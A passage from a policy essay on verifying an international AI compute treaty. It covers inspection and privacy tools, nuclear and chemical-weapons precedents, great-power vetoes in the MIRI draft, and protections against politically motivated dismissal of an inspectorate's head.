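The monitoring equipment could also be used to spy, as UNSCOM's cameras in Iraq reportedly were. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, published designs. The inspected side would scan every device, take a random sample apart and cap how much data the devices could send out. These rules would make it much riskier to install a hidden antenna.

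Automatic tests may miss a violation that nobody foresaw, so Harack and colleagues consider admitting human assessors when a result is unclear. Assessors would remember what they saw, so each might report only a single yes-or-no judgement, perhaps with a flag visible from outside the building, and then accept a ban of several years on working for any state or leading AI company. Harack and colleagues think the most extreme version, in which assessors live in isolation for years, would be unworkable in most cases.

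Some versions of these tools also enforce the rules. For example, the hardware could encrypt a finished model with two keys, one from the company and one from the authority, so that the company could not use the model until the authority released its key. This would encourage companies to cooperate, but it would also let the authority hold back a valuable model during an unrelated dispute. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any such action. A state that wants verification without this risk can leave out the authority's key.

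### Precedents from nuclear and chemical inspection

Since the early 1970s, the IAEA's standard agreement with states that have no nuclear weapons, INFCIRC/153, has required the agency to request only the information it needs for its task and to protect commercial secrets. The agency may give its Board of Governors specific information that the Board needs, but it may not otherwise share what it learns with other states. A government can keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises and have inspectors study it there. The MIRI draft also allows on-site reading, but it reverses the rule against sharing information with other states, in favour of the United States and China.

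Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 of the IAEA's tools. One is a confidential inventory of the hardware in each data centre, modelled on the itemised lists of nuclear material that states send to the IAEA. This inventory would supply the chip count in the example without revealing anything about the models. Krawec rates it hard to introduce at present because no international body has the power to demand it.

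The Chemical Weapons Convention protects secrets during challenge inspections through "managed access". The inspected state may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to whether listed substances are present. It may ask inspectors to choose a sample of rooms instead of entering all of them. If it closes off part of a site, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern by other means. Sampling would suit a data centre well, since inspectors could choose at random which racks to open, but covering the computers would not work because they are what the inspectors need to check.

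American and Soviet inspectors had even less access under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. At certain former missile factories, they stayed at the perimeter, where they could weigh and sometimes x-ray any departing vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile. Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for measuring a data centre's power, heat and network traffic from outside. But they think those measurements would provide only clues, not enough assurance.

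Information barriers, which come from research on verifying nuclear warheads, are the closest analogue to privacy-preserving computation. Measuring a warhead's radiation can confirm that it contains plutonium, but a detailed measurement would also reveal design secrets. An information barrier encloses the detector and its computer in a sealed box that shows only a green or red light. The United States, Russia and the IAEA developed prototypes between 1996 and 2002 but did not put them into routine use. The warhead's owner had to be sure that the box recorded nothing else, while the inspector needed proof that nobody had rigged the light.

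A jointly trusted data centre would raise the same two doubts about a far more complicated machine. Warhead inspectors can also still examine plutonium a year later, but a training run leaves only records, so the data centre's hardware must produce its commitments during the run.

### Who stays outside the monitoring

A size threshold protects small users more simply than any of these techniques, because inspectors never visit users below it. The MIRI draft leaves up to 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth) unmonitored, and very few individuals own more than that. At the speed in the example, a university group with eight H100s could train a model for about 29 days before it reached 10^22 FLOP and had to report the run.

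To stop people from splitting up a large cluster, the draft also counts separate machines as one if the links between them carry more than 25 gigabits a second or if they work together on the same job. Few home internet connections are that fast, so gaming computers on the same street would not count as one cluster unless their owners trained a model together. Governments would still have some information about small users, because they must make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of loose chips.

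Under the threshold, a small company with its own machine could ignore the authority, but people who own no chips and use AI over the internet would have less protection. Their questions go to large data centres, which the authority would monitor. Baker and colleagues include usage data in operators' declarations, since inspectors may need to repeat some of a chatbot's work to confirm that the chips were not being used for training. They propose to analyse these records only inside confidential systems, so chatbot users would depend on those systems to keep their conversations private.

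### What is ready in 2026

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) judged that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but that most other methods needed years of research. Privacy-preserving tests have since reached practical trials. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) describes a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected the code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use this approach widely now.

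| Method | What the authority would learn | Readiness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Number and location of chips | Usable now | Scher and Thiergart |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Whether the groups could train a model together | Probably needs only minor changes to existing equipment | Scher and Thiergart |
| Confidential computing on current chips | Results of agreed tests | Good enough for most commercial secrets, but not for state secrets | Harack |
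| Reports from secure areas of AI chips | What work the chips did | Needs research before official use | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* |
| Gateway on a cluster's network | Commitments to the traffic in and out | Outline design | *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* |

If groups of chips had only slow links to the outside, inspectors could judge the type of work from the cabling, without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry a chatbot's answers but not the data that chips exchange in training. However, 128 H100s training alone at 50 per cent utilisation would still reach 10^24 FLOP in about six months, so the groups would have to be smaller or inspectors would need an additional check.

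Chips with confidential computing are already on sale, but their makers did not design them to resist a great power. Baker and colleagues note that a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's certified security modules in 2020, and that researchers found 55 weaknesses in related Intel and AMD technologies in 2024. Owners usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

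Mathematical proofs might one day replace trust in the chips, but the ones that need less computation have a narrow use so far. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that can detect whether a company has answered a query with a substantially different model from the one it promised, but does not cover training.

Harack and colleagues concluded in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could do so after five years of serious effort. During those years, inspectors would need more physical access to make up for the missing technology. Article VII of the MIRI draft requires the Technical Body to develop better methods, but not to give up intrusive ones when better methods arrive. The founders could add that duty without weakening verification much, provided that the new tools had passed tests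 by both sides.

### Research bans and shrinking computers

These tools are of little use for enforcing a ban on research. Researchers can work out a better training algorithm on paper and test it on fewer than 16 chips without any meter detecting it. For larger runs, a jointly trusted data centre could search the code for techniques that the authority has not approved. But a developer might disguise a new method as an old one, and Harack and colleagues list the automatic checking of algorithms among the problems that still need work. The authority would therefore have to rely on reading code and interviewing researchers, despite the dangers of doing so. A treaty that limited only the size of training runs could avoid much of this intrusion.

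It would also become inadequate sooner as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly fall in compute needs. At that rate, 37 chips could do after three years what took 1,000 in the example. Inspectors would have to measure large clusters much more precisely, as well as search for smaller ones. In a data centre with 100,000 H100s, a 1 per cent accounting error is already enough to hide the 1,000 chips and their forbidden run. Three years later, inspectors would have to account for all but 0.04 per cent of the chips to rule out the training of an equally capable model.

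Baker and colleagues designed their methods for projects that use thousands of chips for months, and they expect external sensors to work best in the early years of an agreement. They doubt that anyone could indefinitely prevent AI from reaching a given level of ability, and would use verification to gain time to build defences. This aim is more modest than the decades-long halt that Scher and colleagues think may be needed.

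## What stops the most powerful states from controlling it?

Better instruments can limit what inspectors learn at a site, but someone still has to decide which sites they enter. Powerful states can influence that decision in four ways: they can gather votes, block what all the other members want if they hold a veto, withhold money, and choose the staff or lend the organisation their own officials. A state with enough of these kinds of influence can escape inspection, or direct it at a rival, without breaking any rules.

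### Who decides under the MIRI draft

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China are the only members of the Executive Council, at least at first. The Council acts by consensus, so either country can block a challenge inspection, the budget, a change of policy or the choice of Director-General. Scher and colleagues also let each member veto any decision of the Technical Body, such as approving a shipment of chips or an exception for a medical model.

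The other parties have no vote. The Council may invite some of them to its discussions, and they may suggest amendments, which the Council need not adopt. Every three years they may attend a review conference, but the draft gives it no power to make decisions. Only the Council can amend the agreement, again by consensus. The United States and China could therefore make their own seats permanent without anyone else's consent. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention and the test-ban treaty, by contrast, a single member can defeat an amendment by voting against it at an amendment conference.

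The cap of 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country offers some protection, although the Council can change the number. The same cap applies to Luxembourg and the United States, so it does more to protect large states from a thorough search than to protect small ones from harassment. The inspected state must also approve the inspectors, whom the Technical Body lists in advance. The draft does not specify what happens if the state rejects them all.

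The veto stops either power from turning the authority against the other. Scher and colleagues add that it protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax the limits, since both powers would have to agree. But it can also stop the authority from tightening them. If the Director-General lowers a compute threshold in an emergency, the change lapses after thirty days unless both Council members approve it. A fixed threshold becomes less effective as algorithms improve, so a government could weaken the agreement just by refusing to lower the threshold.

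### The votes needed to inspect a great power

Suppose American satellites find what looks like an undeclared data centre in western China. China says it is a warehouse, and the United States requests a challenge inspection. Under the MIRI draft, China could block the request by voting no. The United States could likewise block a Chinese request to inspect a suspicious building in Nevada, and Brazil would need the consent of both powers to have either site inspected.

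Scher and colleagues took the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but not its voting rule. Under Article IX of the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council's 41 members, or 31, vote within 12 hours to stop it. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The accuser and the accused take no part in the vote. If China were the accused and both states had seats, it would need 31 of the other 39 members to vote to stop the inspection, so nine abstentions would be enough to let the inspectors in.

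The test-ban treaty puts the burden back on the accuser, who must win votes for an inspection. According to the text in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), at least 30 of the 51 Council members must approve an inspection within 96 hours. The two states concerned may argue their case but not vote. If China were accused, it could block the inspection only by keeping 20 of the other 49 members from voting yes, so abstentions would help it.

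| Agreement | Size of council | Rule for a challenge or on-site inspection | Support an accused council member needs to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 2 | Both members must approve | Only its own vote |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 41 | Goes ahead unless 31 members vote against | 31 of 39 other members |
| Test-ban treaty | 51 | 30 members must approve | 20 of 49 other members, including any that abstain |

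(The last column assumes that the accuser also has a seat.)

The veto would matter less at declared sites, because the MIRI draft provides for routine monitoring there without a new Council vote for each visit. Both powers would also have their own intelligence services, and a refusal would make the accuser more suspicious. The worrying part is that Article XII allows any party with credible evidence to take Protective Actions as a last resort, without a vote beforehand. Under those conditions, the United States could bomb a suspected Chinese site without China's consent, though it would need that consent to send inspectors there. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but a ruling against it would presumably need consensus, so a Council member could veto a ruling against its own attack.

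A rule like the chemical convention's would reduce this danger by giving the accuser a peaceful next step, but it could not force a great power to admit inspectors. The US Congress's 1998 law implementing the convention let the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. Still, a state that refuses an approved inspection publicly breaks the treaty, which it would not do by exercising a right to veto.

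### Why nobody asks for a challenge inspection

The convention's generous voting rule has never been tested. In the first 24 years after the convention took effect in 1997, no member requested a challenge inspection, although the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations in the early years. The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2022) describes how staff must still stay ready for one and report to the Council on their readiness. The test-ban treaty's rule is also untested, because no on-site inspection can take place until the treaty enters into force.

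Syria was the obvious case for requesting a challenge inspection. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and the OPCW verified the destruction of its declared stockpile the next year, but Bashar al-Assad's government kept using chemical weapons (Koblentz, *Chemical Security Is National Security*, 2026). A coalition led by the United States eventually fired missiles at Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have used the treaty instead.

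*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) observes that states have not invoked challenge inspections when a great power backed the violator, as Russia backed Assad. The voting rule does not explain this, because Russia would have needed 30 other votes to stop an inspection. An accuser may fear that it will have to reveal its intelligence, that the inspectors will find nothing and so appear to clear the suspect, or that the suspect's patron will retaliate.

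OPCW members have been more willing to outvote Russia on other matters. In June 2018 they gave the organisation a new team to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, and a Russian-backed attempt that November to curb the organisation's powers failed by 82 votes to 30, according to Reuters (2018). In 2023 they voted Russia off the Executive Council for the first time and elected Ukraine to one of the region's seats. FDD (2024), a hawkish Washington think tank, credits Western unity and rules that let large majorities overcome obstruction, but complains that members had still imposed no consequences for Russia's own use of chemical weapons. Majority voting kept Russia from controlling the OPCW, but it gave other members little control over what Russia did. It also has a drawback for Beijing, which might expect to lose similar votes about AI.

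### Who inspected whom in earlier treaties

In 2026 two short research events produced studies of how arms control treaties have distributed these powers. At a hackathon organised by Apart Research, an AI safety group, a small team coded 128 agreements on three measures: access (the authority to inspect), recourse (the ability to challenge a finding) and burden (reporting and other duties). Agreements with more access generally imposed more burden too, but did not offer a matching increase in recourse. Treaties between two states tended to combine strong inspection with heavy duties. Treaties with more members provided more consultation but weaker inspection powers.

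The other event was a two-day sprint in April for about 60 people, held by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, which maintains a database of arms control agreements. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026), by one team there, sorts 99 verification mechanisms by who does the checking. The parties inspect each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral treaties. An international organisation does the checking under 18 of the 38 in multilateral treaties. Organisations also carry out 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, although they run only about a fifth of all the mechanisms.

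The 9 out of 13 are mechanisms written into treaties, not actual visits. They suggest that states prefer an international body to investigate accusations, where the inspectors' credibility matters most, but they don't show that such inspections succeed. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who drew on the same data, give two reasons for the wider pattern: hundreds of states could hardly coordinate inspections of one another, and an accused state finds it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

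The MIRI draft would have many members, like the treaties that rely on organisations, but it gives much of the inspecting to two of them, the United States and China. Inspection under bilateral treaties was at least mutual, as when American and Soviet inspectors watched each other's missile factories. Under the draft, a large training run in France would need approval from American and Chinese officials, but one in California or Shanghai would not need approval from French officials.

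Both studies used the Alva Myrdal Centre's database, so they are not independent evidence. Coding a treaty's provisions also shows little about who bears the burden in practice. The work was done quickly and contains errors. For example, Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that an AI treaty would be the first multilateral treaty to protect states' own satellites and other remote sensing, but Article IV of the test-ban treaty already forbids members to interfere with them.

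### The case for great-power control, and India's answer

The best argument for giving the United States and China so much control is that no agreement would work without them. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped without enforcing the agreement elsewhere, the next country might catch up in a couple of years. Neither power is likely to submit its most valuable industry to a council that could outvote it. Two members can also change a rule faster than 41 can, which matters when technology moves quickly. Scher and colleagues expect the Council to grow and leave its eventual membership to negotiation.

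The START treaties, which cut American and Soviet (later Russian) nuclear arsenals, are precedents for a two-state arrangement. They had a joint commission that decided by consensus. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how this arrangement broke down under New START, the last of the treaties. The commission stopped meeting after October 2021. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023. A larger council could not have compelled Russia to readmit inspectors, but other members could at least have objected there, and inspections elsewhere could have continued. Under the MIRI draft, a quarrel between the two Council members could stop challenge inspections and budget decisions for everyone.

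The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how excluded states may react. It recognises five nuclear powers and requires its other members to accept inspection and give up nuclear weapons. In return, the five promised to negotiate towards disarmament, but more than fifty years later they all still have nuclear weapons. India refused to sign, calling the treaty discriminatory. It tested a nuclear device in 1974 and weapons in 1998. In 2008, still without signing the treaty, it won an exemption from the main suppliers' restrictions on nuclear trade.

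The Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted despite its unequal terms. It has 191 parties, and Scher and colleagues note that it generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states down. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined and then left. The world has so far survived those four failures. In MIRI's view it could not survive one country building superintelligence, so an AI agreement would need wider consent than the treaty has ever had.

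The comparison is a little unfair to the MIRI draft, which would bind the United States and China to the same limits on training as everyone else. The draft treats countries unequally only in who judges compliance. A country that shared MIRI's fears might accept that, since a superintelligence would endanger its owner too. But one that expected great wealth from advanced AI would have much the same complaint as India, because two rivals would supervise its laboratories and decide the exceptions.

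### Money and staff

A state that loses a vote can still withhold its dues. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the OPCW was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States had not paid its full dues for the year. Sabrina Dallafior, the organisation's new head, told staff that operations would pause in December. The work at risk included the destruction of banned munitions in Syria. The article gives no sign that the United States was trying to influence a particular inspection, but unpaid dues can stop inspectors from working whatever the reason.

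The MIRI draft would leave the authority more financially exposed than the OPCW, because the two Council members alone would fund its regular budget, in shares they agree between themselves. If they split the cost equally, a default by either would remove half the money. Either could also get the same result by refusing to approve a budget. The draft sets no penalty for late payment.

Under the test-ban treaty, all members would pay according to the UN's scale, on which the United States currently owes 22 per cent and China about 20. A member would lose its vote once it owed two full years' dues. Spreading the cost limits the damage that one state can do, but a government could still withhold almost two years' dues without losing its vote. The founders of an AI authority could shorten that period and build up a reserve. A reserve of three months' spending would have covered the OPCW's shortfall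 in 2026, but not a second year of it. The founders would also need a Council of more than two members, because suspending one of two would leave the other in control of the authority.

Powerful states can control an authority through its staff, which can be harder to see than unpaid dues. They can press for a friendly chief officer or push out an unfriendly one, as the United States did when it led the removal of José Bustani from the OPCW in 2002. They can also supply its experts, as they did for UNSCOM in Iraq. The test-ban treaty forbids staff to take instructions from any government, forbids members to try to influence them, and calls for the Director-General to recruit from as many regions as possible. The whole membership appoints the Director-General on the Executive Council's recommendation.

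An AI authority could adopt those rules for its own employees, but the rules would not cover the American and Chinese officials who approve training runs under the MIRI draft, because those officials represent their governments. The founders could instead have international staff approve training runs and let both governments keep observers on site. This would weaken detection only slightly, since the observers could still report what they saw.

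### Loosening the great powers' hold

The voting rule that most needs to change is the one that lets an accused state judge its own case. Requiring that state to stand aside ("recusal") is simple on a council of 41 but impossible on a council of two. If China stood aside, its accuser would decide alone, and if both stood aside, nobody would be left. The council of fifteen in MIRI's earlier treaty would be large enough. Under the chemical convention's rule, stopping an inspection takes three-quarters of the full council. If China and its accuser both stood aside, China would need the votes of 12 of the other 13 members to stop an inspection, so it would go ahead if two of them refused.

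The great powers might accept inspections that are easy to start if they kept their vetoes over amendments and had good protection for unrelated secrets. They might also want a remedy against malicious requests, which the MIRI draft lacks. Under the test-ban treaty, the Council can charge a state for the cost of a frivolous request, suspend its right to make more, or bar it from the Council for a time. Such penalties would discourage abuse without making inspections harder to start.

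Elected and rotating seats would bring in states that neither power had chosen. The OPCW's *Executive Council* page lists 41 seats, which members fill by region for two-year terms. The IAEA gives 13 of its Board's 35 seats to states with advanced nuclear technology, and its General Conference elects the other 22, as Wasil and colleagues describe. The test-ban treaty reserves at least a third of each region's seats for states with relevant nuclear capabilities and gives one seat per region, by rotation, to a country that has waited longest. An AI authority could similarly reserve seats for states that host many chips or make chipmaking equipment, without giving those states a veto.

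One weakness of rotation is that great powers can court temporary members. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a country rose by 59 per cent while it held a rotating seat on the UN Security Council. A government that wanted to block an inspection under the test-ban rule would need to win over at least 20 members, some of them poor. Buying 31 votes in 12 hours under the chemical convention's rule would be much harder.

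Changing the voting rules doesn't help if every state is afraid to accuse another. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose automatic triggers. A monitoring network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and an anomaly in the computing data would start a challenge inspection without any state having to ask. Under such a system, Russia could not have shielded Syria by putting pressure on an accuser, because no state would have had to make an accusation.

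False alarms would be the main difficulty. To use invented numbers, if the network checked 500 American data centres every week and raised a false alarm once in every 1,000 checks, it would raise 26 false alarms a year. That is enough to use up the MIRI draft's 20 inspections before the inspectors find anything. An alarm should therefore lead first to a request for an explanation, for which the test-ban treaty allows 72 hours, and to a visit only if the answer does not fit the data. At an AI site, inspectors would need to watch the building in the meantime, which the MIRI draft allows once the Council has called an inspection.

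Whoever set the trigger would gain some of the power that the accusers had lost. A threshold slightly above the normal electricity use of American data centres could spare them while catching older, less efficient ones in India. The founders could guard against this by publishing the method, testing it on past data from several countries, and requiring a broad majority to change it. Even a fair trigger would work best at sites that already had meters. To find hidden data centres, the authority would often still depend on a government willing to share its intelligence.

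## Can the head of the authority be protected from political dismissal?

The Director-General's staff carry out inspections and report what they find, whatever voting rule starts an inspection. A government that dislikes their findings therefore has a reason to want the Director-General replaced. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to dismiss José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat and the first head of the OPCW, three years before his term was due to end. A tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful, but Bustani never returned to the job.

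### The campaign against José Bustani

The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention appointed Bustani in May 1997 for four years. In May 2000, a year before his term ended, they voted by acclamation to extend it until May 2005. The United States supported the renewal.

By January 2002 American officials were asking Brazil to help remove Bustani, with the support of Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea, as Brugger reported in *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (2002). Brazil replied that it was satisfied with Bustani and had no say in his future, according to his letters in the OPCW's *Note by the Director-General* (2002). In late February the United States told Bustani to resign. He refused and argued that the request broke the convention, which forbids the Director-General from taking instructions from any government.

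Two votes followed under different rules, as Stanič (2004) describes in *Bustani v. Organisation For the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Judgment No. 2232*. In March, an American motion of no confidence failed in the Executive Council because it needed the support of two-thirds of all 41 members, or 28 votes. Seventeen members supported it, 5 opposed it and 18 abstained. The United States then obtained a special session of all member states, where dismissal needed only two-thirds of the votes cast for or against. On 22 April, 48 states voted to dismiss Bustani immediately, 7 voted against and 43 abstained.

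Abstentions had helped Bustani in March, but he warned foreign ministers that in April they would help his opponents, and they did. If 18 of the 43 abstaining states had voted no, he would have kept his post. The 48 states that voted to remove him accounted for 87 per cent of the votes cast but only a third of the OPCW's 145 members. Some may have voted against him to protect the budget, since the United States had hinted that it would withhold its dues if he stayed.

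### Mismanagement or Iraq?

The American case against Bustani was mostly about management. A paper circulated in March listed about thirty complaints, including poor financial control, low staff morale and disregard for the Executive Council. It also accused him of threatening punitive inspections in five states that had complained to him, which would have been a serious abuse if true. At the special session, the US ambassador, Donald Mahley, read from a private offer that he said Bustani had made on 5 April. Under its terms, Bustani would let the United States choose an American as his deputy, and the session would become unnecessary. Mahley's speech, in the Acronym Institute's *Statements to CWC Special Session, April 21*, presents this as proof of bad leadership. If the offer was genuine, it also shows how a head who fears dismissal may bargain away the staff's independence.

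Bustani answered that auditors had found no mismanagement and that Americans had run the organisation's finances from the start. He blamed the shortage of money on inadequate budgets and unpaid dues, including €1.6 million owed by the United States. He believed he was targeted because he was trying to bring Iraq into the convention. Membership would have brought OPCW inspectors to Baghdad, and he thought they would have found no chemical weapons, weakening the case for war. John Bolton, the American official who ran the campaign against Bustani, ridiculed this explanation in the Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq* (2013) and insisted that Bustani was incompetent.

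The best evidence for Bustani's account comes from Bolton's former deputy, Avis Bohlen. She told the Associated Press in 2005 that the Iraq initiative had made Bolton decide Bustani "had to go", according to the Sun Journal. But she and a colleague, Ralph Earle, said the idea of removing Bustani had not started with Bolton, and Earle recalled wider unhappiness with Bustani's management.

Outside observers were divided too. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002) quotes Trevor Findlay, who ran VERTIC, a London research centre on verification. He called the American campaign ham-fisted but thought the OPCW's management and openness needed much improvement. Douglas Scott, of a Canadian group concerned with disarmament treaties, found no legal grounds for dismissal in the thirty complaints.

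Both motives were probably real. Bustani may have managed the organisation badly and also got in the way of American policy on Iraq. The procedure did not require anyone to find out which complaints were true, and the decision members adopted mentioned only a "lack of confidence".

### What the tribunal decided

Bustani took his case to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), a court in Geneva that hears employment disputes from many international organisations. The OPCW argued that the tribunal could not hear the case. In July 2003, the judges rejected three objections in *Judgment No. 2232*.

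The OPCW first argued that Bustani, its Director-General, had no right of appeal because he was not a "staff member". The judges answered that the convention treats the Director-General, like the inspectors, as an international officer who must not take instructions from governments. This made him an international civil servant with the same right to a hearing as his staff.

The OPCW also argued that the dismissal was a political decision by its highest body and therefore beyond review. The judges held that ending one official's appointment early is an administrative decision, whoever makes it and even if the reasons are political. Staff normally had to go through an internal appeals council before coming to the tribunal, but the judges let Bustani skip this step. The council worked under the Director-General, so Bustani's successor would have had the final word on his appeal.

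The judges found that members had called the special session correctly but had given "extremely vague" reasons for the dismissal. They explained that a fixed term protects the independence of an organisation's head, who would be open to pressure at every disagreement if the appointing states could end the appointment whenever they liked. The judges accepted that grave misconduct might justify dismissal, but only after the accused had been able to present a defence to an independent and impartial body. Bustani had answered the charges only before the states that were about to vote on them.

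The judges did not decide whether Iraq was the motive. They had already found the dismissal unlawful, so they did not need to examine Bustani's other arguments, including his claim that the United States had forced the decision by threatening to withhold money.

The judges set the dismissal aside and ordered the OPCW to pay Bustani's salary up to 12 May 2005, minus what it had paid him when he left. They also awarded him €50,000 of the €1 million he had sought for moral injury, and €5,000 in costs. Bustani did not ask for his job back. *New OPCW Head Appointed* (Gordon, 2002) reports that OPCW members chose Rogelio Pfirter of Argentina to replace him on 25 July 2002. That was six days after Bustani filed his complaint and almost a year before he won. The compensation came from the OPCW, so the states that had voted to keep him helped to pay for it, and the amount might not deter a government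 that wants to remove an inspector.

*Casenote*, an academic commentary on the judgment, criticises the judges for treating the Director-General mainly as an employee and only occasionally considering the constitutional role of the head of an international organisation. This approach helps to explain the weak remedy, since money can replace lost salary but cannot give the organisation back an independent head. It also allowed three judges in an employment court to annul a vote of the whole membership without saying much about the limits of the members' political power. But employment law was Bustani's only way into a court. The founders of an AI authority could avoid this difficulty by writing the grounds for dismissal, and a right to have a dismissal reviewed, into the charter.

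### Refusing a new term

The United States opposed Mohamed ElBaradei, the Egyptian lawyer who led the IAEA from 1997, in a way that no tribunal could have reviewed. Shortly before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, he told the UN Security Council that documents about Iraqi uranium purchases were forged. The United States opposed giving him a third term in 2005, citing an informal rule among large contributors that agency heads should serve no more than two. In December 2004, the Washington Post reported that American officials were searching his intercepted phone calls with Iranian diplomats for material to use against him.

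The United States needed 12 of the 35 votes on the IAEA's Board to block ElBaradei's reappointment, and it found little support. It dropped its objection in June 2005, and the Board reappointed him by consensus. In 1996, however, the United States vetoed a second term for UN Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali, whom the Security Council's other 14 members supported. The protection in the Bustani judgment lasts only until the end of a term, because a state that refuses to renew an appointment breaks no contract and need not give reasons.

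Hopes of another job can have a similar effect. Rafael Grossi was running for UN Secretary-General in 2026 while leading the IAEA (Steiner, 2026, *Von Wien nach New York?*). Any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a candidate for that post. In September, the Russian news site Life.ru reported that Iran's foreign ministry had accused Grossi of turning a technical agency into an instrument of political pressure. This doesn't show that his candidacy affected his work, but a charter could prevent such suspicion by forbidding a Director-General to campaign for other offices during the term.

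### The removal of Karim Khan

In July 2026 the members of the International Criminal Court removed its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, for serious misconduct. He was the first chief prosecutor to be removed, and the vote came nearly two years after the allegations surfaced, according to NPR's *ICC member states vote to remove chief prosecutor Karim Khan* (2026). A woman on Khan's staff had accused him of sexual misconduct, which he denies. UN investigators reportedly found evidence to support the allegations. But according to BIICL, a London institute for international law, a panel of judicial experts reportedly concluded that the evidence did not prove misconduct beyond reasonable doubt.

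The members' steering committee went ahead despite the panel's advice, and 82 of the 125 member states voted to remove Khan. The United States had earlier sanctioned him, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, according to Xinhua's *ICC Prosecutor Karim Khan removed from office over alleged sexual misconduct* (2026). The National's *Karim Khan dismissed as ICC prosecutor* (2026) reports that his defenders portrayed the vote as political.

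Khan had much more protection than Bustani. He faced a specific accusation, which was investigated by outsiders, and judicial experts gave their advice before the vote. But the procedure left unclear what should happen if the experts and the states disagreed. The steering committee also merged two planned votes, one on whether Khan had committed misconduct and one on whether to remove him. A commentary in Just Security discusses the objection to merging the votes but finds the defence's procedural complaints weaker overall than the defence's supporters do. Before the vote, Opinio Juris' *Removing the ICC Prosecutor?* (2026) argued that any decision to set aside the experts' advice needed reasons strong enough to survive review, perhaps by the same tribunal that had heard Bustani's case.

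### The recall rule in the MIRI draft

Article III of the MIRI draft requires no grounds or hearing for recalling the Director-General and names no court that could review the decision. Since the draft's Executive Council acts by consensus, a recall would apparently need the agreement of both the United States and China. This rule would have kept Bustani in office, because China voted against his dismissal.

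The Director-General has no protection from dismissal if the United States and China agree. If the Director-General found that American and Chinese companies had both exceeded the training limit, and both governments wanted to keep this quiet, they could recall the Director-General the same day without giving a reason.

Either power could also block a second term by itself, because reappointment needs consensus too. A Director-General in the third year of a first four-year term might have to decide whether to press for answers about a suspicious building in Nevada. A year later, the United States could end that person's career at the authority by withholding its own consent, whereas it had needed 11 other votes to block ElBaradei's reappointment.

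The same rule could keep a bad head in office. The Director-General decides which activities are safe enough to exempt from the training ban, and can create or disband technical divisions, including the one for legal matters and compliance. If a Director-General took bribes to exempt a Chinese company, the United States could veto the exemption if it learned of the bribes, but it could not recall the Director-General without China's consent. Either country can therefore keep a corrupt head in office, and the two together can still remove an honest one.

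### Removing a head for cause

Mahley told the special session in 2002 that the management of any international organisation needs the support of its members. On this view, a Director-General resembles a prime minister, who leaves office after losing the confidence of parliament. Unlike a prime minister, though, a Director-General is responsible for inspecting the members for secret weapons. The tribunal's reasoning makes the Director-General more like a judge, whom the parties to a case must not be able to dismiss. This comparison is also imperfect, because a Director-General manages a large staff and budget and may do it badly.

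A charter could start with the grounds for dismissal that Scott suggested in 2002: corruption, disobeying the governing bodies' directions and exceeding legal powers. An AI authority would also need the power to remove a head who leaked secrets, concealed a violation or became too ill to work. Incompetence is harder to include, since "poor management" can easily be used as a pretext for dismissing a head over a lack of confidence. The founders could limit this ground to cases where outside auditors had identified particular failures and the head had not corrected them in a reasonable time.

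Someone independent would have to establish the facts. Opinio Juris' *Lessons from the Karim Khan Affair and Proposals for Reform* (2026) proposes that judges, perhaps former members of the court, should first decide whether misconduct occurred. States could vote on removal only if the judges found that it had. Under this rule, members could not have voted to dismiss Bustani merely for a lack of confidence. States also could not have removed Khan on the panel's reported finding, so the standard of proof matters a great deal. Proof beyond reasonable doubt suits a criminal trial, where the accused may go to prison. A somewhat lower standard would be reasonable for deciding who should run an inspectorate, provided the charter set it before anyone was accused.

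The size of the majority matters as well. Applying other organisations' rules to the 48 votes against Bustani gives different results:

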